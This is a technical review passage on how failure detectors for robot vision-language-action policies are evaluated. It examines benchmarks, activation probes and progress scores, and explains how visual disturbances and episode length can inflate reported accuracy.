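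There is less evidence for the other datasets. I-FailSense creates failures by pairing competent demonstrations with the wrong instruction, and Grislain and colleagues did not test it on natural failures. FailSafe helped VLAs making their own mistakes, but only in simulation. Song and colleagues say that real failure data will be essential because VirtualHome's images and physics differ from those of the real world.

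Some natural failures are also hard to manufacture by altering one step of a demonstration. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that repetition loops and unstable grasps were common in every policy tested on a low-cost physical arm. A script that misses an object and then plays its remaining keyframes never retries the grasp, so it can't produce a repetition loop. One remedy, described in *WorldGuide*, is to train on both scripted faults, which supply coarse mistakes such as knocked-over objects, and failures from half-trained policies, which come much closer to success.

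FailBench is the broadest test so far. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and about three quarters of the failures were natural. They compared each fine-tuned detector with the general VLM it was made from. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures.

| Detector | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
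|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| I-FailSense, trained on CALVIN | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |

The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Guardian and I-FailSense differ too little from their base models to show any benefit from fine-tuning. Without the two sources that come from Pacaud and colleagues' own datasets, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model scores 0.639. Part of that gap may come from the format, since most of the sources are videos of whole attempts and Guardian was trained on pictures taken before and after a single sub-task.

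RoboFAC's published accuracy was 80.6 per cent, but 79.7 per cent of the examples in that test were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same dataset, it classified 58 of the 60 examples as failures.

Natural failures are only slightly harder to detect than deliberate ones. Across all 13 detectors in FailBench, balanced accuracy averages about 0.65 on the four sources with deliberate failures and 0.61 on the eight with natural ones, though the sources also differ in their tasks and cameras. A detector's training data seems to matter more. Guardian scored 0.85 on BridgeData failures made with its own developers' method, higher than any other detector, but 0.51 on natural failures from RH20T.

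## Transfer from one visual disturbance to another

Researchers often make a robot fail by disturbing its camera images, which is quicker than waiting for it to make mistakes. A detector trained on the resulting rollouts may learn to recognise the disturbance instead of the failure.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on 100 simulated rollouts with normal images and 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. The robot failed 43 of the normal rollouts and 83 of the blocked ones. Across all 200 rollouts, a detector that output 1 when the rectangle was present and 0 otherwise would flag 83 of the 126 failures and leave 57 of the 74 successes unflagged. Its AUROC would be 0.71, close to SAFE's scores on unseen tasks with the same VLA. Within either the blocked or the normal rollouts alone, its AUROC would be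 0.5.

### A probe trained on blocked images

Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks with 20 starting states each. They ran all 100 starting states under four conditions: normal images, occlusion (a black rectangle), camera jitter (which shifts the image and leaves a black margin) and colour shift (which rescales the red, green and blue channels). The conditions change only the image that OpenVLA receives, not the instruction, the physics or the test for success. Occlusion cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent.

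A program logged a failure when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped what it was holding, or got hardly any closer to its target for 25 steps. If none of these happened, the program used the end of the rollout as the failure time. Nobody checked the times by hand. A good monitor should give high scores to the last 15 steps before the logged time, so the results concern task failure rather than hallucination.

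Mahato and Ren trained two linear monitors, which both use one vector of activations $h_t$ per step. The mean-difference monitor averages these vectors over each rollout, and then over all failed rollouts ($\mu_f$) and all successful ones ($\mu_s$). It scores a step by how far its vector points in the direction from success to failure:

$$r_t=h_t\cdot\frac{\mu_f-\mu_s}{\|\mu_f-\mu_s\|}.$$

The other monitor is a logistic regression trained on individual steps, which learns a weight for each dimension of the vector. Its positive examples are the last 20 steps before a failure, and its negative examples are steps from successful rollouts or from more than 60 steps before a failure.

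Mahato and Ren trained both monitors only on occluded rollouts, then applied them to camera jitter without refitting. The table gives scores at layer 16 for steps within failed rollouts. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a second measure of ranking.

| Monitor | Occlusion, AUROC | Occlusion, AUPRC | Jitter, AUROC | Jitter, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.062 |
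| Mean difference | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.635 | 0.051 |

A baseline that measures how much OpenVLA's actions vary when the image changes slightly scored 0.496 under occlusion, no better than guessing.

Every rollout in the test where the logistic probe reached 0.972 was occluded, so it can't have reached that score merely by detecting the rectangle. But most of its advantage over the mean-difference monitor is specific to the occluded rollouts. Under jitter, its lead shrinks from 32 points to 5, and when the test also includes successful rollouts, the mean-difference monitor is slightly ahead, at 0.731 against 0.725.

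AUPRC is much lower than AUROC because few steps come just before a failure. Precision is the share of flagged steps that come just before a failure, recall is the share of pre-failure steps that the detector flags, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 but an AUPRC equal to the share of pre-failure steps. Mahato and Ren don't report that share, but it is probably about 3 per cent, because the mean-difference monitor at layer 10, which ranked steps only a little better than chance, had an AUPRC of 0.035.

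A detector that flags 24 of 30 positive steps and 5 per cent of 970 negative ones would rank steps well by AUROC, but 49 of its 73 flags would be false alarms, giving a precision of only 33 per cent. The probe's 0.352 under occlusion is therefore far better than guessing, while its 0.062 under jitter is only about twice chance.

### The same episodes twice

Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on separate runs, but both runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, and the disturbance depends only on the seed, task, episode and time step. The second run may therefore largely recreate the first, and a probe that memorised the failures in one could recognise them in the other. Keeping all the steps of an episode on the same side of the split doesn't solve this, because a near-copy of the episode may be on the other side.

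The score of 0.972 therefore shows that a linear probe can separate, after the fact, the steps before a failure from earlier ones, but not that it would predict a failure in a new rollout, which Mahato and Ren don't claim. They recommend repeating the test with new starting states and seeds. They also note that they trained the probe on a window of 20 steps but scored it on one of 15, and that they had no fixed rule for choosing layers. The probe scored 0.952 at layer 8 and 0.801 at layer 10, and they did not test the other 29 layers.

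The jitter test is a little more informative. It uses the same tasks and starting states, but the arm takes a different path once the images differ. A score of 0.689 suggests that some of the signal is not tied to the black rectangle. That part could still come from general damage to the image or from how far the task has advanced.

### Warnings in undisturbed rollouts

To turn the scores into warnings, Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores across all steps in undisturbed rollouts. A warning starts after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasts three steps, and is followed by a five-step pause. The layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per undisturbed rollout, and the other monitors gave 3.97 to 6.05.

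This threshold would make almost any monitor noisy, because 5 per cent of undisturbed steps lie above it by construction. The published figures imply that these rollouts lasted about 380 steps on average, so about 19 steps per rollout were above the threshold. SAFE's conformal threshold instead limits the share of successful rollouts that ever raise an alarm. Some of the 3.32 warnings may also be correct, since OpenVLA often fails on normal images. However, Mahato and Ren counted the warnings in the same rollouts they used to set the threshold, and new rollouts could produce more.

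Under occlusion, the probe gave 10.02 warnings per rollout, with an average lead time of 182 steps before the logged failure, although it was trained to identify only the last 20 steps. Rather than predicting failure, these early warnings may reflect the occluding rectangle raising the scores throughout the rollout. The AUROC within occluded rollouts would not reveal this.

The colour-shift rollouts could have helped to settle this. None of the 100 failed, so AUROC can't be computed for them, but any warning under this disturbance would have been false. Mahato and Ren don't report how many warnings there were.

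The absence of failures under the colour shift may reflect an error in the records for that condition. A colour shift could plausibly do no harm, since *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that six robot policies were mostly robust to changes in lighting, although camera changes reduced their average success rate to 58 per cent. It is much less plausible that the shift would fix all 43 failures that occurred with normal images from the same starting states.

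### A score for stalled progress

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a detector for π0.5 using a linear probe that estimates how much of the task remains. Their later *Progress Probes P²* develops the same idea. The 2026 probe trains on successful demonstrations and not on disturbed rollouts, so it can't learn a disturbance from its training data. At step $t$ of a demonstration that lasts $T$ steps, the label is $1-t/T$, which falls from 1 to 0 and needs no human labelling.

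While the robot runs, the detector compares the probe's estimate $\hat\tau_t$ with the share of the task that should remain, given the average duration $\bar T$ for that instruction:

$$V_t=\hat\tau_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\bar T}\right).$$

Suppose a task normally takes 100 steps. At step 60, 40 per cent of it should remain. If the arm is stuck at a stage it normally reaches by step 30, the probe should output about 0.7, so the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

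The score needs no failure labels, but it needs an average duration, which has to be supplied for a new task. The score also depends on elapsed time. At step 150, the expected share is −0.5, so even a robot that appears to have finished scores 0.5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the probe decodes progress. Larger probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse than probes trained on the true labels. For one task, they also compared a probe on π0.5's activations with one on the raw observations. On rollouts from outside the training distribution, the activation probe explained 81 per cent of the variation in progress, while the raw-observation probe's outputs were far outside the range from 0 to 1. These controls support the progress estimate, but they don't show that slow progress indicates failure.

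The probe is also insensitive to the instruction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced "pear" with "apple" in the text and left the image alone, its output hardly changed. A robot that smoothly fetches the wrong fruit would appear to be progressing well. They trained another probe, at a deeper layer, that did respond to the swap, but its fit to progress fell from an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.33. The disturbance tests use the first probe.

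### Disturbances left out of training

Bhardwaj and colleagues disturbed the images with random noise, a colour shift, blur, or three black squares. The disturbance began 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the way through the rollout, and π0.5 then continued from the disturbed images. They collected 300 undisturbed rollouts and 3,600 disturbed ones from six VLABench tasks.

The table compares the AUROC of the progress score with that of SAFE's two networks, both for whole rollouts and for individual steps, where a step is a moment when the policy makes a new plan. SAFE's networks were trained on undisturbed rollouts and on rollouts with two of the four disturbances, with the other two held out. The progress score was not trained on any of the disturbances.

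| Disturbance | Progress, rollouts | SAFE-MLP, rollouts, included | SAFE-MLP, rollouts, held out | Progress, steps | SAFE-MLP, steps, included | SAFE-MLP, steps, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.963 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.816 | 0.862 |
| Colour shift | 0.950 | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.811 |
| Blur | 0.977 | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Occlusion | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.934 | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.858 |
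| All | 0.960 | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.839 | 0.844 |

SAFE-LSTM scored 0.835 on rollouts with included disturbances and 0.857 on those with held-out ones. It scored only about 0.64 on individual steps for both kinds of disturbance.

The progress score is the best of the three on whole rollouts for every disturbance. On individual steps, SAFE-MLP does better than it under colour shift and occlusion, even when those disturbances were held out.

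SAFE-MLP therefore transfers well to new disturbances, but this is not evidence that it has learned to recognise failure. The tests count every disturbed rollout as positive, even if the robot still finishes the task, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report how often that happens. A detector that responds to any damaged image would do well on all four disturbances. SAFE-MLP does worse on held-out rollouts only for colour shift, which is also the only disturbance that leaves the detail in the image intact. That would fit a detector of damaged images, though the difference is small compared with the variation between splits.

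The same labels may understate how well the progress score detects failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that colour shift and occlusion leave enough of the scene visible for the policy to keep making progress on the task. If so, a failure detector should not raise an alarm at those steps, but the test counts the lack of an alarm as an error.

### New tasks, same disturbances

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the detectors on three of the six tasks and tested them on the other three, using all 20 possible splits. The SAFE detectors' training data again included disturbed rollouts.

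| Detector | Rollouts, seen | Rollouts, unseen | Steps, seen | Steps, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress score | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.796 | 0.833 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.827 | 0.849 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.775 | 0.719 | 0.986 | 0.859 |

SAFE-MLP performs best on unseen tasks by both measures. On individual steps, it beats the progress score by 10 points and is the best or joint best detector on every unseen task. On whole rollouts, it leads by about 7 points, and the two tie on one task, picking up a mahjong tile.

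SAFE-MLP's score does not fall on new tasks here, but it fell by more than half on new skills in the VLA-TuG study, where the labels recorded real failures. The contrast may come from differences in tasks and measures, but it would also arise if SAFE-MLP were detecting the visual disturbance. Blurred images of a flower and a toy share the blur, while a failed pour and a failed grasp may have much less in common.

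### Controls that separate failure from disturbance

The most direct control is to include disturbed rollouts that succeed and to label every rollout by its outcome. The simulator in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) disturbs a scripted robot, then determines success from the final positions of the objects, because some disturbed attempts still work. *EqC* (2026) also labels rollouts strictly by outcome, so a detector gets no credit for interrupting a robot that is coping with an unfamiliar scene.

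This control can reveal large differences between detectors. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a policy and measured how much they disagree while turning random noise into an action. Their tests included disturbed simulations and a physical robot with new objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. The disagreement score raised no alarm in 81 per cent of successful rollouts, compared with 58 per cent for LogpZO and 54 per cent for RND, two detectors of unfamiliar images.

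A stricter control compares failures and successes under the same disturbance at the same strength. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, used this control with disturbed actions rather than disturbed images. They took successful demonstrations, introduced faults such as a weak grip or an early release at several strengths, and replayed them in simulation to see which failed. They then fine-tuned a world model on the results and used its predicted chance of success as a detector.

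Across all test replays, the model's AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743. Within 21 groups that each had one type of fault at one strength, the average rose from 0.537 to 0.714. Recognising the fault can't help within a group, so most of the improvement must come from something closer to the outcome. The improvement was uneven, though. For tilted wrists, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of successful replays that the model wrongly predicted would fail also rose, from 35 to 68 per cent. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of training, the model's errors on the resulting failures fell slightly in one test group and rose in another.

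Having both successes and failures under disturbance is useful in training as well as in testing. The disturbed simulated rollouts that Rajaprakash and colleagues added to SAFE's training data for OpenVLA included 144 successes and 112 failures. A detector can't fit these labels by recognising the disturbance alone, although doing so would still help somewhat, since only 18 per cent of the undisturbed training rollouts failed. Training with both extra objects and reworded instructions gave a best F1 score of 0.959, compared with 0.922 for visual changes alone. They warn that the detector may still do worse under disturbances unlike those in its training data.

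Mahato and Ren propose another control, a monitor that uses only the camera image. If it did as well as the activation probe, there would be no reason to think OpenVLA's activations add anything. They could also test their probe on the failures that occurred with normal images, since a failure detector should work without a rectangle. A robot in use may also meet a new task and a new disturbance at once. Neither study tests that combination, because Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the two separately and Mahato and Ren kept the tasks the same.

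## When episode length gives away the answer

A detector can also score well by responding to how long a rollout lasts. Many simulators stop a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task but let a failing robot continue until time runs out, so the length of a rollout reveals whether it succeeded.

Li and colleagues found this problem in their own tests of how rewording a VLA's instruction changes its plans. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 500 times on LIBERO-Spatial. The policy plans eight actions, carries them out and then plans again. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 planning steps, and failed ones took 28. Ranking the rollouts by their number of steps gave an AUROC of 1.000.

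### How a counter passes for a detector

Suppose a detector adds 0.3 to its score at every step, whatever happens. A typical success takes 13 steps and ends with a score of 3.9, while a typical failure takes 28 steps and ends with 8.4. Any threshold between those two scores separates them, even though the score measures only the episode's length.

With a threshold of 6, the alarm sounds at step 21 of every rollout that lasts that long, so it is a timeout. Timeouts are useful, but an engineer can set one without labelled failures, and this one sounds when three quarters of the failed rollout has passed. It also transfers badly, because it would interrupt nearly every success on a new task that normally takes 25 steps.

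Length can affect a score that isn't a running sum, too. Many evaluations use the highest score in a rollout, and a longer rollout has more chances to reach a high one. Suppose a detector outputs an independent random number at each step. Across one success and one failure there are 41 numbers, and the highest is equally likely to be any of them. Since 28 belong to the failure,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{28}{13+28}=0.68.$$

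Averaging over steps would remove this advantage for random numbers, but not for a score that rises over time. Scoring every rollout at the same percentage of its length doesn't solve the problem either, because the halfway point comes later in the failure (step 14) than in the success (step 6 or 7).

Training can make a detector rely on length even more. If every step of a failed rollout is labelled as a failure, then every step past the length of the longest successful rollout has that label, so any feature that tracks elapsed time will predict failure. VLAs probably have such features, since Bhardwaj and colleagues could decode task progress from π0.5's activations.

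### Whole rollouts and the first five steps

Li and colleagues compared four scores that don't need failure labels. Three measure how much the planned actions change when the researchers reword the instruction, crop and recolour the image, or add noise to the VLA's activations. The fourth, temporal consistency, measures how much each new plan differs from the previous one. The scores never influenced the robot, so all four apply to the same rollouts.

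Li and colleagues scored the rollouts in full and then again using only the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached. In this second, fixed-prefix comparison, the counter gives every rollout a score of 1.5, so its AUROC is 0.5. OpenVLA-OFT failed only 14 of the 500 rollouts, so the researchers repeated the test with an extra mug in the scene as a distraction, and it failed 51 of 500. The table gives AUROC.

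| Score | Standard scene, whole rollout | Standard scene, first five steps | Extra mug, first five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Noise in activations | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Temporal consistency | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

Two of the four scores are perfect on whole rollouts, but in the standard scene none of the four is distinguishable from guessing after five steps. Episode length may not explain the whole drop, because a robot that makes its first mistake at step 10 may show no sign of trouble by step 5. The whole-rollout scores could therefore reflect some real evidence of failure, but there is no way to tell how much, because simply counting steps detects failure just as well.

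The standard scene also has too few failures to rule out a modest early signal. With 14 failures and 486 successes, a detector that guesses at random would get an AUROC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95 per cent of tests. Even temporal consistency's AUROC of 0.629 is within that range. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the result to low statistical power and don't treat it as evidence that the scores contain no signal.

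With 51 failures, the range of scores expected from guessing narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58. Only the rewording score falls outside it, and its signal is weak, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.512 to 0.683. A threshold that catches 80 per cent of the failures also flags 67.5 per cent of the successes, so 100 rollouts with ten failures would produce eight correct alarms and about 61 false ones.

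Comparing individual steps can hide the same problem. In the scene with the mug, the researchers scored each step by how much the planned actions changed when they altered the instruction, the image or the activations. The median for each of these three scores was 1.4 to 1.5 times as high in failed rollouts as in successful ones. But the failed rollouts contributed 28 steps each and the successful ones about 13, so much of the failure data comes from a stage that most successes never reached. In the first five steps, two of the three scores were no better than guessing at telling failures from successes.

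### Comparing only rollouts that are still running

A fixed prefix removes the effect of length but only tests early detection. To test later detection, Li and colleagues borrowed a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death. At each moment, it compares only patients who are still alive.

For robots, this means taking the rollouts still running at step $t$, scoring each on what has happened so far, and measuring how well the scores separate eventual failures from eventual successes. At step 12, the counter gives every remaining rollout a score of 3.6, so its AUROC is 0.5. Repeating the measurement at every step produces a curve instead of a single number.

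In the mug scene, the rewording score had an AUROC of 0.598 to 0.620 at each of the first seven steps, while the other three scores stayed near chance. The others began to rise above chance at about step 8. By about step 12, activation noise and temporal consistency had overtaken the rewording score and reached 0.70 to 0.79.

Part of this order follows from how the scores work. Temporal consistency needs a previous plan, so it can't be computed at step 1. The rewording score is available before the arm has moved, so, like SAFE's earliest alarms, it may identify difficult tasks rather than mistakes. It may also identify instructions that are easy to misread. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the study's 240 rewordings changed the task, and such changes could make the plans disagree even when the robot is doing well.

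The early result is also less secure than seven significant steps in a row might suggest, because the comparisons use largely the same rollouts and Li and colleagues did not correct the intervals for testing four scores at seven steps. They tested one policy under one change of scene and do not claim that the result holds generally.

Comparing only the rollouts still running at each step introduces its own selection effect. The late results use 85 to 175 rollouts, which include all 51 failures, because these ran to the time limit, but only 34 to 124 of the original 449 successes. The remaining successes are the slow ones, perhaps because the robot missed a grasp and tried again, or because the task takes longer. The AUROC at step 12 is therefore computed on a different set of successes from the AUROC at step 3, and the rise between them does not measure improvement on a fixed set of rollouts.

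The comparison also deliberately ignores elapsed time, which itself helps predict failure. Failures make up 10 per cent of the rollouts at the start, but 29 to 60 per cent of those in the late groups. An operator therefore already has reason to check on a robot that is still working late in an episode. A detector is worth adding if it improves on that rule, and the still-running AUROC measures what it can add.

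### What the published tests rule out

Li and colleagues did not run SAFE or check whether published detectors have the same problem. That depends on whether rollouts continue after success and which part of each rollout counts.

| Test | After the robot succeeds | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, AUROC on LIBERO | Rollout stops | Highest score up to a common step for each task |
| SAFE, SimplerEnv and Franka | Rollout continues to a fixed time | Highest score in the rollout |
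| SAFE, alarms on LIBERO | Rollout stops | Alarms, with no common cut-off stated |
| Hide-and-Seek | Not stated | An alarm at any step |
| VLA-TuG | Not stated | In failures, an alarm by the onset; in successes, any alarm |

For SAFE's AUROC results on LIBERO, Gu and colleagues scored each rollout only up to the length of the shortest one for the same task. They point out that without this cutoff, a score equal to the elapsed time would detect every failure perfectly. The cutoff prevents a detector from using length to separate failures from successes within a single task. It also makes the test strict, because if a robot drops an object after the point where the fastest success ended, the rollout still counts as a failure that the detector should have caught.

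A smaller leak may remain between tasks, because each task has its own cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 100 steps for a task that fails in 10 of 50 rollouts, and 200 steps for one that fails in 30 of 50. A detector that only counts steps can't separate successes from failures within either task. But if the evaluation ranks all 100 rollouts together, the detector gives higher scores to the task that fails more often and gets an AUROC of 0.71. This could raise the AUROC of SAFE-MLP's running sum on LIBERO if longer tasks fail more often, or lower it if they fail less often.

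Episode length cannot explain SAFE-MLP's scores on unseen tasks in SAFE's other two tests, SimplerEnv and the Franka arm. In both, all rollouts of a task last equally long, whether they succeed or fail. Recognising the task doesn't help the detector either, because Gu and colleagues scored the single unseen SimplerEnv task for each robot separately and recorded equal numbers of successes and failures for every Franka task.

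With a fixed duration, though, the recording of a success includes the time after the task is complete, so a detector can learn what a finished task looks like. A running sum that stops rising at completion will end lower than one that keeps rising, even if the detector gave no warning before the mistake. AUROC over the whole rollout doesn't distinguish recognising a finished task from detecting a failure early.

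Gu and colleagues describe the cut-off only for the AUROC results, not for training or for their tests of alarms on LIBERO. If those tests used full-length failures, a counter could do very well. If false alarms were allowed in 20 per cent of successes, the counter's alarm would sound once 80 per cent of successes had finished, while all the failures were still running. It would catch every failure, for a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90. This assumes that the new tasks take about as long as those used to set the threshold.

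The same concern applies to Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy, which counts an alarm at any step of a failed rollout as correct. Park and colleagues report no common cut-off and no length-only baseline. The rollouts evidently differ in length, because the paper pads the successful ones used for calibration to a common length by repeating the final score. If the score is a running sum, the threshold would then level off after the successful rollouts end, while a failed rollout's score could keep rising past it.

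Some evidence suggests that Hide-and-Seek isn't just a timer. A timer's score peaks at the end of a rollout. In failed rollouts, Hide-and-Seek's score peaked on average 51 per cent of the way through with OpenVLA and 55 per cent with π0. In simulation, its LSTM also uses only the latest 16 groups of steps, which cover 64 steps with OpenVLA and 128 with π0, so it cannot count from the start. It could still infer elapsed time from the VLA's features, and a longer rollout gives it more chances to raise an alarm.

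The length problem is also unlikely to explain Hide-and-Seek's lead over SAFE-MLP. A running sum benefits most from extra steps, and Park and colleagues attribute SAFE-MLP's late alarms to its tendency to favour later steps. It remains uncertain how much of either detector's balanced accuracy comes from length. Checking this would require only the lengths of the existing rollouts, with no new robot runs.

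VLA-TuG's main measure does not credit alarms raised after a failure begins, so a detector gains nothing when a failed rollout continues until time runs out. A timer set to raise an alarm once most successful rollouts have finished would usually be too late to catch GR00T's wrong-object failures in LIBERO-X, which tend to begin early.

Length can also count against a detector under this measure, because a false alarm counts whenever it comes. If a success lasts 28 steps and a failure begins at step 13, the random detector from earlier has only a 13/41 (0.32) chance of giving the failure the higher score in time. Podolinsky and colleagues do not state whether successful rollouts continue after the task is complete. If the rollouts do continue, the extra steps create more opportunities for false alarms.

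A timer's alarms could still count as successful detections when failures begin very late. When GR00T worked plausibly but too slowly in LIBERO-X, the failure's onset was set at the 60-second time limit, so any earlier alarm counted as in time. These timeouts make up only 0.2 per cent of the LIBERO-X failures and at most 2.7 per cent in the other tests, too few to affect the results much.

VLA-TuG's training labels also avoid the usual link between late steps and failure, because they leave out everything after the onset. SAFE's labels include those steps, so in the comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues, a network trained on SAFE's labels may have learned to give high scores late in a rollout, when high scores no longer earn credit. This may partly explain why leaving out the later steps helped so much on new skills. Scoring the same networks at each step only on the rollouts still running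 would test this.

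## Detectors that learn without examples of failure

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and VLA-TuG all train on failed rollouts, so a robot has to fail many times before the detector works. Other detectors train only on successful behaviour and raise an alarm when the robot departs from it. Published tests of these success-only detectors measure how well they detect task failure, and none of the tests has labels for hallucination.

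### The case against collecting failures

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes failed rollouts as costly and potentially unsafe to collect. A robot might have to drop a glass or drive its gripper into a table many times to supply enough examples. Developers often already have successful examples, because many robot policies learn by imitating successful demonstrations.

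A classifier trained on some kinds of failure may miss new kinds. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy failing in six different ways at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table.

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect for policies that each perform a single task, and it needs no examples of failure. It trains a score on successful demonstrations. The best of the scores they tried was LogpZO, which measures how unfamiliar the camera images and the robot's position are. FAIL-Detect then uses successful rollouts to set a conformal threshold that varies over time. Using whichever score did best in each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on a physical robot with two arms.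 These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the engineer has to choose a score before knowing which one will do best.

The physical robot folded a red towel and wiped up a spill. Xu and colleagues then changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel or giving the robot a green cloth instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds set in the familiar conditions, some scores flagged most rollouts, including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set from successful rollouts in the new conditions worked better, but those rollouts have to be collected first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes should perhaps count as failures because the robot's movements were so slow and jerky. An operator might agree, but the detector would then be flagging poor movement as well as failed tasks.

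### VLA-FAIL: unfamiliar features and unstable plans

VLA-FAIL extends the idea to VLAs and combines two scores. One measures how far the VLA's internal features are from those in its training data, and the other measures how much its successive plans disagree.

The feature score uses the last layer, which produces one vector for each future action. π0.5 and X-VLA, the two VLAs in the tests, turn random noise into actions, so these vectors change with the noise even when the camera image stays the same. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by computing the vectors from the same noise sample every time. Before deployment, it runs the VLA over its fine-tuning demonstrations and calculates the mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ of the vectors at each position $s$ in the plan. For a new observation with vectors $f_s$, the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance:

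$$d=\max_s\,(f_s-\mu_s)^\top\Sigma_s^{-1}(f_s-\mu_s).$$

The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, a value 1.0 away from its mean adds 4 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, and 100 when it is 0.1. This method has no second distribution for failures, unlike the Mahalanobis method in the tests of SAFE and VLA-TuG.

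The plan score relies on the same overlap as STAC but needs only one plan at a time. On most of the physical tasks, π0.5 planned 20 actions, carried out ten and then planned again, so the last ten actions of the old plan covered the same period as the first ten of the new one. VLA-FAIL averages the difference between the two planned gripper positions and divides it by the distance the new plan covers along each axis. A disagreement of 1 cm therefore counts as 0.1 during a 10 cm movement but 0.5 during a 2 cm one, where precision matters more. A robot that is doing well may sometimes change its plan, so the final score is a moving average with a weight of 0.9 on its previous value, and only repeated changes raise it much.

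The alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, so the combined false-alarm rate can reach 10 per cent even if both limits hold.

VLA-FAIL was tested on six physical tasks: stacking toy blocks, putting cubes in a drawer, nesting cups, moving a carrot between pans in a toy kitchen, stacking two T-shaped pieces and loading a toy mixer. Both VLAs had been trained on every task, but in roughly a third of the rollouts the layout or the objects differed from those in training. Every rollout ran to the time limit, even after a success, so its length could not reveal the outcome. The table gives the percentage of failures caught, and the percentage of successes in which the combination raised a false alarm.

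| Task and VLA | Plan score | Feature score | Either | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 82 | 3 | 82 | 14 |
| Blocks, X-VLA | 47 | 7 | 52 | 0 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 50 | 61 | 69 | 33 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 40 | 96 | 96 | 7 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 94 | 44 | 96 | 8 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 89 | 1 | 89 | 12 |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| T-pieces, π0.5 | 35 | 53 | 66 | 0 |
| T-pieces, X-VLA | 89 | 87 | 89 | 0 |
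| Mixer, π0.5 | 17 | 24 | 33 | 0 |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 90 | 89 | 92 | 17 |

The table leaves out π0.5 on the cups task because its published figures are identical to X-VLA's, which looks like a copying error.

With π0.5, the feature score alone misses nearly every failure on the blocks and kitchen tasks. The plan score alone misses most of X-VLA's failures on the drawer task. Seligmann and colleagues found that the plan score works well when the robot moves in jerks, while the feature score is better when it retries the same movement endlessly or makes a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. State hallucination may well be this last kind of failure, since an arm may move smoothly to the plate while holding nothing. Both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

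Some of the missed failures are due to the thresholds. Seligmann and colleagues had 20 successful rollouts per task for calibration. With a limit of 5 per cent, the conformal rule takes the score at rank $\lceil 21\times 0.95\rceil=20$, which is the highest of the 20, so one success with an unusually high score can set the threshold too high for failures to reach. This probably happened to the feature score on the blocks task with π0.5, which caught only 3 per cent of the failures even though its AUPRC was 0.73, well above the 0.44 expected from guessing. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. X-VLA succeeded only about 22 times with the T-pieces, so after calibration about two successes were left to test for false alarms.

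When the plan and feature scores are used only to rank rollouts, combining them doesn't help on average. Over the six tasks with π0.5, the plan score has a mean AUPRC of 0.83 and the combination 0.77. With X-VLA, both means are about 0.94. The feature score mainly helps by raising alarms earlier, since it needs no smoothing, and by providing a backup on tasks where the plan score's threshold fails.

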